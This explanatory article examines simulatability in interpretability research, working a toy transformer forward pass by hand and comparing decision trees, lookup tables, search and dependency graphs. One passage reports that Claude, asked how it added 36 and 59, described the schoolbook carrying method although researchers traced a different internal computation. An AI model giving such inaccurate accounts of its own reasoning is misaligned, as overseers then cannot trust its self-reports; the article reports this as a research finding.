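# Simulatability: whether a person can follow a model's computation

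## Models, programs and what transparency asks of them

A machine-learning model is simulatable if a person can take an input, work through what the model does with it, and arrive at the model's output in reasonable time. The idea belongs to interpretability research, which studies how people can understand trained models. It is a pressing matter for transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, because nobody wrote down the procedure they follow. Ordinary computer programs are the obvious comparison, since people write them and a patient reader can follow a short one line by line. Whether programs are easier to follow than models depends on what each one is and what a reader has to do to follow it.

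### Functions with parameters and written instructions

A trained model is a function that takes an input and returns an output. Its designers choose the function's general form, and training sets its parameters, the many numbers the designers left open. Suppose a small model sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Its designers decide that it will add up one number for each word in the review and return "positive" when the total is above zero. Training on thousands of labelled reviews adjusts these numbers until the model's answers mostly match the labels. It might end with +1.7 for "great" and −2.3 for "hated". Different numbers would give a different function of the same form.

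A program can do the same job by following written instructions. Mueller's university lecture slides, *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II* (2026), show one that consists of a few keyword rules, each chosen by a person. The program labels a review positive if it contains "great", "good" or "love", negative if it contains "bad", "worst" or "hate", and positive otherwise.

In principle, a person with pencil and paper can run either of these. The model requires some addition and the program some searching. A large transformer requires only more arithmetic of a familiar kind, and although the amount may be absurdly large, a person could do each step.

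A person can have a model's numbers or a program's source code without understanding what they do. For example, one short program repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. A child can carry out every step, but someone who knows the complete program will not guess that a start at 27 climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1.

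The gap is wider for trained models, because developers design the training and choose the data but do not write the resulting procedure. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares understanding a transformer to a programmer's attempt to recover readable source code from a binary, machine code that contains every instruction the computer runs but that hardly anyone can read.

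### One pass through a transformer

A transformer language model takes text and returns a score for every token that might come next. One run from text to scores is called a forward pass. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the standard design. The opening of one of its example phrases, "Thanks for all", is short enough to follow through that design.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Here the three numbers might be 5, 4,000 and 10,532. Each number corresponds to one row of a large table of parameters, the embedding matrix. That row is a vector, or list of numbers, and is the model's starting representation of the token. In the simplest designs the model then adds a second vector that depends only on the token's place in the text, so that "all" in third place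 starts out differently from "all" in first place. The original transformer of 2017 used vectors of 512 numbers. To allow calculation by hand, this example uses vectors of two numbers, and "all" starts as (1, 1).

That starting vector begins the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Three tokens have three streams. At any point, a stream is just the sum of the embedding and whatever the layers so far have added. Elhage and colleagues, whose paper popularized this picture, stress that the stream does no processing of its own.

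The attention heads come next and move information between positions. At every position, a head multiplies the stream by three matrices of parameters to get three vectors, called the query, key and value. To update "all", the head compares the query at "all" with the keys at "Thanks", "for" and "all" itself, which gives three scores. A standard operation called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. For example, scores of 1, 0 and 2 become weights of about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The head then mixes the three value vectors in those proportions. If the values are (4, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), the mixture is (1.63, 0.85), and adding it to the stream at "all" gives (2.63, 1.85).

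The vector at "all" now depends on the two earlier words as well. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, because the model must learn to predict a token without seeing it. The position of "for" can therefore draw on "Thanks" and on itself, but "Thanks" can draw only on itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head has two separable jobs. Queries and keys determine which positions information comes from, while the values, together with a further matrix that maps the result back into the stream, determine what information is passed on.

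After attention comes an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small two-layer network that transforms the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get the activity of a set of neurons, replaces negative results with zero, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. Suppose the toy model has two neurons. One computes the vector's first number minus its second, which is 0.78. The other computes the second minus the first, which is negative and so becomes zero. If the first neuron's result is added to the first slot of the stream, the vector at "all" becomes (3.41, 1.85).

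The last step compares the final vector at the last position with one vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score, or logit. Suppose there are only two candidates, "the" with the vector (1, 0) and "of" with (0, 1). Their scores are 3.41 and 1.85, and a softmax turns these into probabilities of 83 and 17 per cent. The software picks a token, most likely "the", appends it, and runs the model again on four tokens.

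A real transformer differs from this mostly in size. It rescales the vector before each attention layer and each MLP, a step called layer normalisation, and it runs several attention heads in parallel. An attention layer and an MLP together form a block, which is repeated many times; Jurafsky and Martin give 12 to 96 blocks or more. With the dimensions of the original transformer (vectors of 512 numbers, eight heads and 2,048 neurons in the MLP), one block of this kind has about 3.1 million parameters.

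Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, completes a sentence with the sport that a named athlete plays. The 1,500 athletes in the study played baseball, basketball or American football. A surname alone does not usually identify the sport, so the model has to combine the parts of the name. Attention in the first two layers does this at the name's last token. The MLPs of the next five layers convert the combined vector into one from which a weighted sum can identify the sport. In layer 16, an attention head carries the sport from the name to the end of the sentence, where it raises the score of the right word. When the team replaced everything from that head onward with a simple readout built from the head's weights, accuracy in telling the three sports apart fell only from 100 to 98 per cent.

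The team had every weight of the five MLP layers but still could not work out, neuron by neuron, how the layers turn a name into a sport. Hazy Research's later paper, *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), instead gives a method for constructing MLPs that store facts, including ones that can handle the imprecise queries that attention supplies inside a transformer. This is progress on understanding how an MLP *could* store facts, but it does not settle how a particular trained MLP does.

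### How a model works and what else one can say about it

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished two things that researchers had been calling by the same name. Transparency is understanding how a model works inside. A post-hoc explanation accounts for an output after the model has produced it, and may be useful without describing the mechanism. Lipton warns that the distinction is not absolute.

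Anthropic's work on its Claude models provides an example of both transparency and post-hoc explanation. The researchers found that when Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, it uses two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the answer, the other computes its exact last digit, and together they give 95. This account of the computation is an example of transparency. When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it gave a post-hoc explanation, describing the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method is a valid way to add, but it does not match the steps the researchers traced.

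Post-hoc explanations still have value. A doctor may well want to know that a model classed a tumour as malignant because it resembles certain earlier tumours. Doctors explain their own diagnoses in much the same way, and their colleagues do not trace the workings of their brains. But a false explanation can easily satisfy its audience.

Looking inside a model does not guarantee transparency either. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that several interpretability methods, including some that work directly on a network's internal activity, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are still random and which have learned nothing. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. A traced mechanism therefore needs its own test, such as changing part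 of it and checking how the output changes. Anthropic's researchers found an intermediate step representing Texas when Claude named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced Texas with California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. But they say that their method captures only a fraction of the computation on a short prompt, and that a person needs a few hours to make sense of the result.

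Lipton divides transparency into three levels. Simulatability, at the level of the whole model, means that a person can work through the entire computation. Decomposability, at the level of the parts, means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency, at the level of the training algorithm, means knowing how training behaves, for instance having a proof that it will settle on a unique solution.

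Researchers disagree about how much decomposability to expect of large models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, now gives more of its effort to safety work that should produce benefits within about 18 months. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is far more hopeful. His working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters, and that the field misread early evidence of hopelessly tangled neurons. If he is right, decomposability is achievable, but simulatability would not follow, because a person could know what every neuron does and still have far too many of them to work through.

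### Why anyone wants to follow a computation

One reason to want to understand a model is to check its decisions. A bank that turns down a loan application may have relied on a false premise, and an applicant who can see the premise can contest it. The grounds for a decision can also affect whether it is legal, as when a hiring model relies on race, directly or through a proxy. For these purposes, Lipton thinks an explanation must rest on claims that someone could show to be false, and must come with a way to change the decision if they are, rather than merely reassure people.

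Another use of transparency is to find errors that test scores hide. Lipton retells a case from Caruana and colleagues in which a model for predicting death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than other patients. This was true in the records, because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld the treatment that had kept them alive. Measuring accuracy on the same records would not have exposed the problem, because the model was right about those records. A similar need arises with current language models. Lindsey says that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what was happening inside a model when it acted, and that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

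Lipton makes two points against insisting on transparency. The first is that if trust in a model means only confidence that it will perform well, then good enough performance should be sufficient, and transparency adds nothing. This holds only as long as the cases the model is used on resemble the ones it was tested on. The second is that insisting on transparency can reduce predictive power, so a hospital that rejects a more accurate model because it is opaque may serve its patients worse.

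Often they do not, which is why people also want to predict what a model will do with new inputs. In the later published version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton imagines an image classifier trained on pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. It may learn to label anything orange a basketball, and it will still score well on held-out pictures from the same collection. Mueller's keyword program has similar faults. It labels "The movie was great" and "I hated it" correctly. But it labels "The film was not good" positive because the sentence contains "good", and it labels "It was dull" positive because no keyword matches and the last rule applies. Anyone who reads the rules can find both mistakes without running the program.

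## What simulatability means

The keyword rules for film reviews are easily simulatable because they fit on a few lines and each takes a moment to check. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* suggests that to understand a model fully, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction".

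Without the time limit, every model would meet this definition, even a large transformer. The definition also requires the reader to follow "every calculation", so correctly guessing the output from experience with similar inputs does not count.

Lipton also gives a stricter version, in which a person can contemplate the entire model at once. This fits the common view that a linear model with a few non-zero weights is easier to interpret than one that gives a weight to every feature. But some models that are easy to run are hard to contemplate in this way.

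### Size and inference

The clearest case is a decision tree, which consists of yes-or-no questions about the input. The reader starts at the top, and each answer leads down to another question or to a leaf, which holds the output. Suppose a bank uses a tree with nine questions on every path. The tree has a depth of 9 and 1,023 nodes, of which 511 are questions and 512 are leaves. A clerk decides a loan application by answering nine questions, which takes a minute and a half at ten seconds each. Reading every node at the same pace takes nearly three hours, and the clerk will still not have the whole tree in mind.

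Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the model's total size and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction (inference). The gap between them grows quickly as a decision tree gets deeper, because each extra level roughly doubles the number of nodes but adds only one question to a path. A tree of depth 19 has more than a million nodes, yet a person can work through a prediction in about three minutes.

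Whether the length of one path or the size of the whole tree matters depends on what the reader wants to know. The nine answers on one applicant's path are enough to check why the bank refused that applicant. They are little help in finding out whether the tree ever refuses people for living in a certain postcode, because a question about postcode could be anywhere among the other 502.

A small model can also take many steps to run, like the two-rule program that repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. In a standard transformer, a larger model generally needs more computation per token, because nearly every weight outside the embedding matrix is used to process every token.

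Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that the limits of human cognition allow its meaning to vary by only several orders of magnitude. An impatient reader might allow one minute, and a devoted one might allow a working month of 160 hours, about 10,000 times as long. Many disputes about whether trees and rule lists are simulatable fall within that range, but large language models are far outside it. Pythia 2.8B, for example, needs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token. At ten seconds per multiplication, one token would take a person nearly 4,000 years of full-time work.

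Lipton also argues that no class of model is inherently simulatable. Linear models, rule lists and decision trees can all get so large that a compact neural network is easier to follow. A linear model with 10,000 inputs requires 10,000 multiplications, whereas the two-neuron MLP in the toy transformer required eight.

Researchers still label whole classes of models. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 methods on 216 datasets and assigned each a main kind of transparency. They labelled decision trees simulatable, along with symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. They labelled linear models decomposable, although a person can run a linear model with three inputs in under a minute. The label for trees is defensible because they limited ordinary trees to a depth of six, and so to at most 127 nodes.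 Without that limit, the same training method could produce trees too large for a person to follow.

### What a verdict depends on

Simulatability is a relation between a model and a reader. A test of it must specify the reader, the aids and time available, the inputs the reader must handle, how much error is allowed, and the operations (primitives) that the reader may treat as single steps. Changing any one of these can turn a pass into a fail.

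Philosophers of science reached a similar view about computer simulations. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) start from Paul Humphreys's definition, which says a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. They say this knowledge requires both access to every step and the ability to survey the steps, which means checking all of them in finite time. If a computer discards its intermediate results, the person lacks access. Saving a log solves that problem, but the log may be too long to check.

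The distinction helps show why speed is a minor obstacle. Creel points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that even the simplest calculation runs too fast for anyone to watch. A programmer can still examine the code and the logs afterwards. Length is a more serious obstacle, because checking every step of a long program by hand could take more than a lifetime.

The length of a computation depends in turn on the primitives. Durán and Formanek give the example of a half-adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits. Someone who already knows how it works may take its result as given. A machine-code program that prints "hello world" is opaque to most people, but not to a reader who knows the computer's hardware this well. Similarly, when computing the softmax in a transformer, a reader with a scientific calculator can treat each exponential as one step, while a reader restricted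 to addition and multiplication has to sum a series for every score.

Whether the bank's decision tree counts as simulatable also depends on the time and materials a person has. A clerk with a printed copy can work through it in ninety seconds but would fail if given only a minute. Hardly anyone could do it without the printed copy.

Whether a person can simulate a program can depend on the input. The halving-and-tripling program takes five steps from 32 and 111 from 27, so a reader who needs five seconds per step and has five minutes will finish the first run but not the second. Creel objects to Lipton that a model might have one path that anyone can follow, such as one that immediately returns an error message, and that this would hardly make the model transparent. Requiring the reader to step through every possible path does not work either, since the number of possible inputs is unlimited.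 Lipton's wording could mean either one path or every path. The most sensible interpretation is that the reader must be able to run the model on any input that comes up, as someone who has learned long division can divide numbers they have never seen. The time limit then applies to the longest run among the inputs that matter.

The allowance for error is the easiest setting to overlook. Wu and colleagues trained neural networks with a penalty that favours networks a small decision tree can imitate. In *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a forum post about AI alignment, Barnett says that these networks are still not simulatable, strictly speaking, because a person who has only the tree is running an approximation. According to a passage from Wu and colleagues' paper quoted in a comment on the post, the trees agree with their networks on about 85 to 90 per cent of test examples. That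 may be good enough for someone who wants a rough idea of what the network does, but not for someone investigating a failure, which may be one of the cases where the tree and the network disagree.

Lipton says that any claim about interpretability should be based on a specific definition. For simulatability, a definition is not enough, because two people can share Lipton's and still disagree about whether the same decision tree is simulatable if only one of them assumes that the person has a printout of it.

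### Prediction, parts and runs

Many papers use "simulatability" to mean something else. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses it to mean how well people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations. The test is forward simulation, in which people or language models predict a model's outputs on new inputs, often before and after seeing explanations.

A predictor can do well at forward simulation without following any of the model's computation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the answers of text classifiers. On several datasets, the language models matched the classifier more than 70 per cent of the time when they had only a description of the task and the names of the classes, without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. The researchers had chosen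 test cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would have scored only 50 per cent. The language models therefore also reproduced many of the classifier's mistakes, perhaps because the same texts mislead both.

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) quotes definitions of both kinds and states the predictive one formally. A user can predict the system if translating an input into their own terms and applying their mental model of the system gives the same result as running the system on that input and translating its output. This condition compares only the results, so a mental model that works by entirely different steps can satisfy it.

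Decomposability is also separate from simulatability. Suppose a model multiplies three anonymous features by 0.4, −1.2 and 3, then adds the results. Anyone can run it by hand without being able to say what its parts mean. A linear model with 100,000 named medical measurements might have a plausible meaning for every weight, but nobody could run it by hand in a day. Even a plausible meaning can depend on which other features the model includes. Lipton points out that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

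Algorithmic transparency concerns training, so the size of the finished model hardly affects it. For linear models, the proof that training settles on a unique solution holds for 100,000 inputs as well as for three. Mathematicians may have no such proof for a neural network, even one small enough to compute by hand.

Creel divides transparency differently, by what a person knows about a computation. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened when a particular machine ran the program on particular data. Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others.

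Some of the examples come from scientific software that uses no machine learning. Climate models lose functional transparency through kludges, local fixes that make the code work but have no theoretical justification. A model can appear to follow an algorithm that its kludges have changed. In cosmology, researchers on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same model with two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors previously unknown in their field. In balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays can flip bits and corrupt the data even when the code is correct, so a person who studies only the code will not find the cause.

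Working through a model by hand does not guarantee any of these. A person who traces a small neural network neuron by neuron knows every step but, as Creel notes, may still have no idea why it classifies an image correctly or how much each neuron contributed. Hand calculation also misses hardware errors, so if a bit flips during the real run, a person who makes no mistakes will get a different output from the computer's.

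### Whether anyone can simulate a superhuman model

Barnett thinks that Lipton's definition has an awkward consequence for people who want to understand very capable AI systems. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If a model is simulatable, a person can work through its procedure on any input and reach the same output in reasonable time.
2. A person who can do this can do what the model does, and do it equally well.
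3. A superhuman model does its task better than any person can.
4. Therefore, no superhuman model is simulatable.

Lipton had a related worry that some arguments against black-box models seem to rule out any model that could match or surpass people on complex tasks. Barnett regards the conclusion as a fault in the definition. Under that definition, Monte Carlo tree search, a method for choosing moves in games, would count as uninterpretable simply because it plays well, even though people understand how it works.

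The argument depends on what "any person" means in the third premise. If it means people as they are now, the conclusion does not follow, because people may get better at the task once they have the model's procedure. If it means people who have the procedure, the conclusion follows, but only because the premise assumes that nobody can carry the procedure out. A commenter on Barnett's post makes a practical version of this objection, that training might produce a radically simple method nobody had thought of, which people could then step through easily.

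In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Goel and Goldstein (2017) built weighted checklists that people can apply mentally, and tested them on judges' decisions to release or detain defendants before trial. The checklists significantly outperformed the judges. They also did as well as random forests (models that combine many decision trees) trained on all the available features. The comparison with judges relies partly on estimates, because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. If the estimates are right, a judge who memorised a checklist could simulate a model that makes better decisions than judges do.

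The second premise holds only if the reader can finish the simulation within the time the task allows. For example, a chess program may be superhuman at three minutes per move. A reader who needs a year of arithmetic to reproduce one of its moves cannot play at that level within the same time limit.

The argument still holds for an important group of models. A person cannot simulate a model by Lipton's standard if its advantage comes from a great deal of computation and no shortcut is available. Game search is an example, and large neural networks may well be another.

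Barnett distinguishes two kinds of simulatability. Decision simulatability is close to Lipton's notion. It means that a person can step through the procedure and reach the same output as the model for any input. Theory simulatability means that a person can study the algorithm for a few hours, give up all the material, and then run the algorithm with a pen and a blank sheet of paper, however long that takes. Nobody can memorise a large set of weight matrices in a few hours, so the person must learn how the procedure works.

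The theory test removes the limit on running time, adds a limit on study time, and takes away the text of the model. It therefore tests size more than inference. The relevant size is that of the model after the reader has reduced it to something they can remember.

One commenter questioned whether this is a new kind of simulatability. They argued that a person with enough paper can run any program, so the natural distinction is compressibility, or how short a description of the algorithm can be. Barnett agreed that the ideas are similar and offered "practically simulatable" as a better phrase. The commenter then noticed that the two ideas differ when a short description exists but nobody can find it in the time available. For example, a simple formula might generate a million weights that look like noise to anyone who sees only the weights. The commenter later suggested a measure called Kt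 complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This still differs slightly from Barnett's test, which limits the time for study but not the running time.

Another objection was that a person could learn the training method and the random seed, then rebuild a neural network by hand from its training data. Barnett replied that the person would also have to memorise all the data and labels, and that even then, this would only show that the training procedure was transparent, whereas the aim is to understand the model. The definition was never meant to be precise, and in the replies Barnett resorted to asking informally whether you would know how to carry out the algorithm on paper.

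### Four difficult cases

To compare the tests, suppose the reader is an educated adult with a calculator who takes ten seconds per step. For decision simulatability, the reader has the full text of the model and one working day.

Monte Carlo tree search repeats a simple cycle. From the current position, it follows the moves that have done best so far, with some preference for moves it has rarely tried. It adds a new position at the end of that path, plays the game to the end with random moves, and records the result for every position on the path. After many cycles, it chooses the move it has tried most often. A person could learn this in an hour or so and run it on blank paper, so it passes the theory test, but it fails the decision test because choosing a single move would take nearly 1,400 hours with 10,000 cycles of 50 moves each. A reader who rolls dice for the random moves may also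 choose a different move despite following the procedure correctly, so matching the program's output requires using the same random numbers.

It is debatable how much a person understands after passing the theory test in this way. *An Analogy for Interpretability*, a forum post, discusses a tiny program that wins a game by searching the tree of possible moves. The post suggests that the tree, a giant lookup table that the opponent cannot comprehend, is what really wins, and that a person would have to fit the whole tree in their brain to interpret the program. This seems too strong, since the rules of the search do explain why the program tends to find good moves, though not why it chose a particular move in a particular game. In Creel's terms, a person who knows only the rules has functional transparency but lacks run transparency.

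A huge lookup table passes the decision test but fails the theory test. Suppose a sorted table has a billion entries, each giving the output for one input. A reader can find any entry in about 30 comparisons, or about five minutes, by repeatedly checking the middle entry and discarding the half that doesn't contain the input. With only blank paper, the reader can't work out the outputs unless the entries follow a rule, as in a table of the squares of the first billion whole numbers, which reduces to "multiply the number by itself". Passing the decision test means little here, because the reader doesn't learn why an output is right or what the next row contains.

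For a very deep tree, the result depends on its shape. A balanced tree of depth 30 has more than two billion nodes and is much like the lookup table. A person can follow it in five minutes with the text but can't follow it without the text. A tree can also be a single chain of 10,000 questions, where one answer to each question leads to an output and the other leads to the next question. This tree has only about 20,000 nodes, but its longest run takes almost 28 hours, so it fails the decision test. It also fails the theory test if the questions are unrelated. But if the questions are whether the input is divisible by 2, then by 3, then by 4 and so on, the reader only has to remember one sentence.

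One critic in the comments objected to calling trees interpretable and neural networks uninterpretable. The critic argued that only a large tree will be accurate on a hard task such as classifying images, and that nobody could operate such a tree even after studying it for a while. Barnett accepted that large trees are much less interpretable than small ones.

A large neural network fails both tests, and extra time helps with only one of them. One person working full-time would need more than four years per token to compute a single block of the original transformer, which has 3.1 million parameters. That person would then have simulated the block in the decision sense. A team of 4,000 people could process one token through Pythia 2.8B in about a year, with each person doing about 700,000 multiplications, but nobody on the team would have followed the whole computation.

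After a few hours of study, a person could not run either network on blank paper, however much time they had. Someone would first have to find a much shorter description of what the weights do. Barnett considered extracting such a description from a trained network as pseudocode, and predicted that this would be "really hard to do in general".

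## Following information through a program and through a transformer

To step through a computation, a reader has to know which earlier values each value is computed from. A dependency graph shows this with a node for every value and an edge from each value to every value computed directly from it. A reader can follow the edges backwards from an output to find everything it depends on, or forwards from an input to find everything it can affect. Information flow means these dependencies together with what the values carry, such as a price or the fact that a word is someone's name.

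### A five-line program

Suppose a shop uses this program to work out what a customer owes, given the price of an item in pounds, the quantity, and the weight of the parcel in kilograms:

```
goods    = price × quantity
postage  = 0 if goods ≥ 50, otherwise 2 × weight
subtotal = goods + postage
tax      = 0.2 × subtotal
total    = subtotal + tax
```

Without the constants, the graph has eight nodes and nine edges. The table lists the edges by the value they lead to and gives each value for two orders.

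| Value | Depends directly on | Order of five | Order of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| price | (input) | 12 | 12 |
| quantity | (input) | 5 | 3 |
| weight | (input) | 3 | 3 |
| goods | price, quantity | 60 | 36 |
| postage | goods, weight | 0 | 6 |
| subtotal | goods, postage | 60 | 42 |
| tax | subtotal | 12 | 8.40 |
| total | subtotal, tax | 72 | 50.40 |

This is a static graph, which shows what could depend on what. Anyone can draw it from the code without running the program. The two right-hand columns each come from a trace, the record of one run. In the order of five, the program never reads the weight, so the edge from weight to postage has no effect, and a parcel of 30 kilograms would cost the same £72. In the order of three, all nine edges matter.

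The edge from goods to postage stays in both runs because the value of the goods determines which half of the line applies, even though no arithmetic turns 60 into 0. Programmers call this a control dependence, and a customer who asks why postage was free needs to know about it.

A trace can also be much larger than the static graph. The static graph of the halving-and-tripling program has only a few nodes, but a run that starts at 27 passes through 112 numbers.

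### Clicking back from a result

Some programming tools automatically build the dependency graph of a single run. Bond, Pake and colleagues (2026) propose "literate execution", in which a reader explores a finished run with explanations attached to its values. Their language, Fluid, produces such a graph, called a dynamic dependence graph, alongside every result.

One example is matrix convolution, a common step in image processing. The program slides a 3×3 filter over an image, represented as a 5×5 grid of numbers, and computes each cell of a new grid from a small neighbourhood in the old one. When a reader clicks a cell of the result, Fluid highlights the cells of the image and filter that contributed to it. It also displays the nine intermediate values that the program averaged, with a short note by the program's author.

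Building such a graph requires deciding what counts as a dependency. If one factor in a multiplication is zero, Fluid links the product to that factor alone, because the product would be zero whatever the other factor was. In the shop's program, an order of zero items would make the goods depend on the quantity but not on the price. Fluid also records no dependency when a program only looks up a field or an entry in a table, so a value the reader expects may be missing from the graph.

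The same method works forwards. *Cognacy Queries over Dependence Graphs for Transparent Visualisations* (Bond, David and colleagues, 2024) describes software that lets a reader select one figure in a table of projected methane emissions. The software highlights one point on the plotted curve and three on a moving average, then finds the four other emissions figures that those points also depend on. The software answered 81 per cent of the test queries fast enough to seem instantaneous, compared with 25 per cent for a method based on replaying execution traces.

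A reader who clicks on the moving average learns that it came from three numbers, but not that the program added them and divided by three. A program that took their median would produce the same links. The 2024 paper calls this transparency "purely extensional" and says that explanations that include the operations could get very large. Literate execution partly fills this gap by showing intermediate values, but only those the author marked in advance. Its designers have not yet run a formal user study, so it is unknown how much the tool helps readers work out results for themselves.

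### The residual stream as a sum

A transformer has a dependency graph too. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a reader can split it into the contributions of separate components. Elhage and colleagues analyzed small transformers this way in 2021, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still treats the approach as central to the field.

In the toy transformer that continued "Thanks for all", the final vector at "all" splits like this:

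(3.41, 1.85) = (1, 1) + (1.63, 0.85) + (0.78, 0)

The terms on the right are the embedding, the attention head's output and the MLP's output. The score of "the" is the first number, so the embedding contributes 1 point, the head 1.63 and the MLP 0.78. The head's share splits by token. "Thanks" adds 0.96, which is its weight of 0.24 times its value of 4, while "for" adds nothing and "all" adds 0.67.

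Layer normalisation complicates this in a real model because it rescales the vector before each layer. But for a given input, it multiplies all the contributions by the same factor, so a reader who has that factor from the trace can still split the sum into its contributions.

The effect of removing a component can differ from the component's own term in the sum. Removing the head would lower the score of "the" from 3.41 to 1, a drop of 2.41, although the head's term is only 1.63. The remaining 0.78 is the MLP's term, which is the difference between the two numbers in the stream after the head has added its output. Without the head, the stream would still be (1, 1), the difference would be zero, and the MLP would add nothing. The reader needs both the sum and the edge from the head to the MLP to see this.

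A large model has a great many such edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual graph, in which the nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge means that one component reads what another has written to the stream. Every component can read the output of every component in earlier layers. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, which makes 156 components. If a head's query, key and value count as separate inputs, there are 32,491 edges between these components, the embedding and the final output, and 31,320 of them lead into heads.

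### How attention sets the route

A transformer's static graph lets information reach a token from any earlier position. The attention weights determine how much comes from each, and the model recomputes them for every input. They work much like the condition in the postage line, but they never switch a route off completely, because a softmax gives every earlier position a weight above zero. If someone rewrote a transformer in Fluid and clicked on its output, the software would highlight the whole text.

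For a text of 1,000 tokens, each head can move information between 500,500 pairs of positions. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) shows that a model can work with far fewer. After extra training that penalised the use of these connections, GPT-2 used 0.22 per cent of them on average, and its prediction loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. At that rate, about 1,100 of the 500,500 pairs would remain. A second model, OLMo, used 0.44 per cent. The extra training changes the model, however, so the result does not show which connections the original relied on.

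How much a token adds to a prediction depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. In the toy example, "all" has the largest weight, 0.67, but "Thanks", with a weight of 0.24, adds more to the score of "the" because its value vector is larger. Elhage and colleagues found heads that put most of their attention on a default token when nothing in the text matches. That token's value vector is so small that the head moves almost no information. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that attention shows where information may travel, but not always what the information is or whether the prediction depends on it.

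Information can enter a head by three routes, through the query, the key or the value, and the route changes its effect. Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later comes to "Aunt" again. A type of head called an induction head can predict "Sally", with the help of a head in an earlier layer:

1. At "Sally", the earlier head copies information about the previous token, "Aunt", into the stream.
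2. The induction head computes its key at "Sally" from this copy.
3. Its query at the second "Aunt" matches that key, so most of the attention weight goes to "Sally".
4. The value at "Sally" raises the score of "Sally" as the next token.

The copy of "Aunt" affects only where the induction head takes information from. If it had entered through the value instead, the head would have passed on the wrong word, "Aunt". An edge that only connects the two heads doesn't show this difference. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, the only significant connections between heads in different layers ran through keys, and all came from one head in the first layer.

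*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces why a head attends where it does on a single prompt. The method, ACC++, splits the residual stream at the position the head attends from and the position it attends to into the outputs of earlier components, and estimates how much each output raises the attention weight. It removes the largest contributions until the weight falls below a threshold, then does the same for the heads that produced them. The test sentences introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop at "John gave the bottle to", where the right next word is "Mary". For these sentences, the graphs it traces in GPT-2 Small have 85 nodes and 154 edges on average.

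The graphs change when the order of the names changes. If the correct name comes second in the opening pair, four heads mark it as the second item of a pair, and a later head uses that mark to find it. If the correct name comes first, the same later head depends on vaguer cues about repetition and parallel structure. A reader who had traced one kind of sentence would be wrong to expect the other to work the same way, even though the weights and the static graph are identical. The method also does not trace what caused an MLP to produce its output.

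### Counting the paths

The sum can be expanded into more terms if the model has no MLPs. Elhage and colleagues suggest running such a model once to record its attention weights, then running it again with those weights held fixed. Each head is then linear, and so, apart from layer normalisation, the scores are a linear function of the input tokens. This means the layers can be multiplied out into a sum of terms, like brackets in algebra.

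Take a model with heads *a* and *b* in its first layer and *c* and *d* in its second. Writing 1 for information that passes a layer unchanged in the residual stream, the expansion is:

(1 + *c* + *d*)(1 + *a* + *b*) = 1 + *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* + *ca* + *cb* + *da* + *db*

Each of the nine terms is a path from the embedding to the output. The path *ca*, for example, goes through head *a* and then head *c*. With H heads in each of L layers, there are L brackets of 1 + H terms, and so (1 + H)^L paths. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) count the paths by length. A path of length *l* goes through one of the H heads in each of *l* layers and skips the other layers, so there are C(L, *l*) × H^*l* paths of that length. By the binomial theorem, the counts for all lengths add up to (1 + H)^L.

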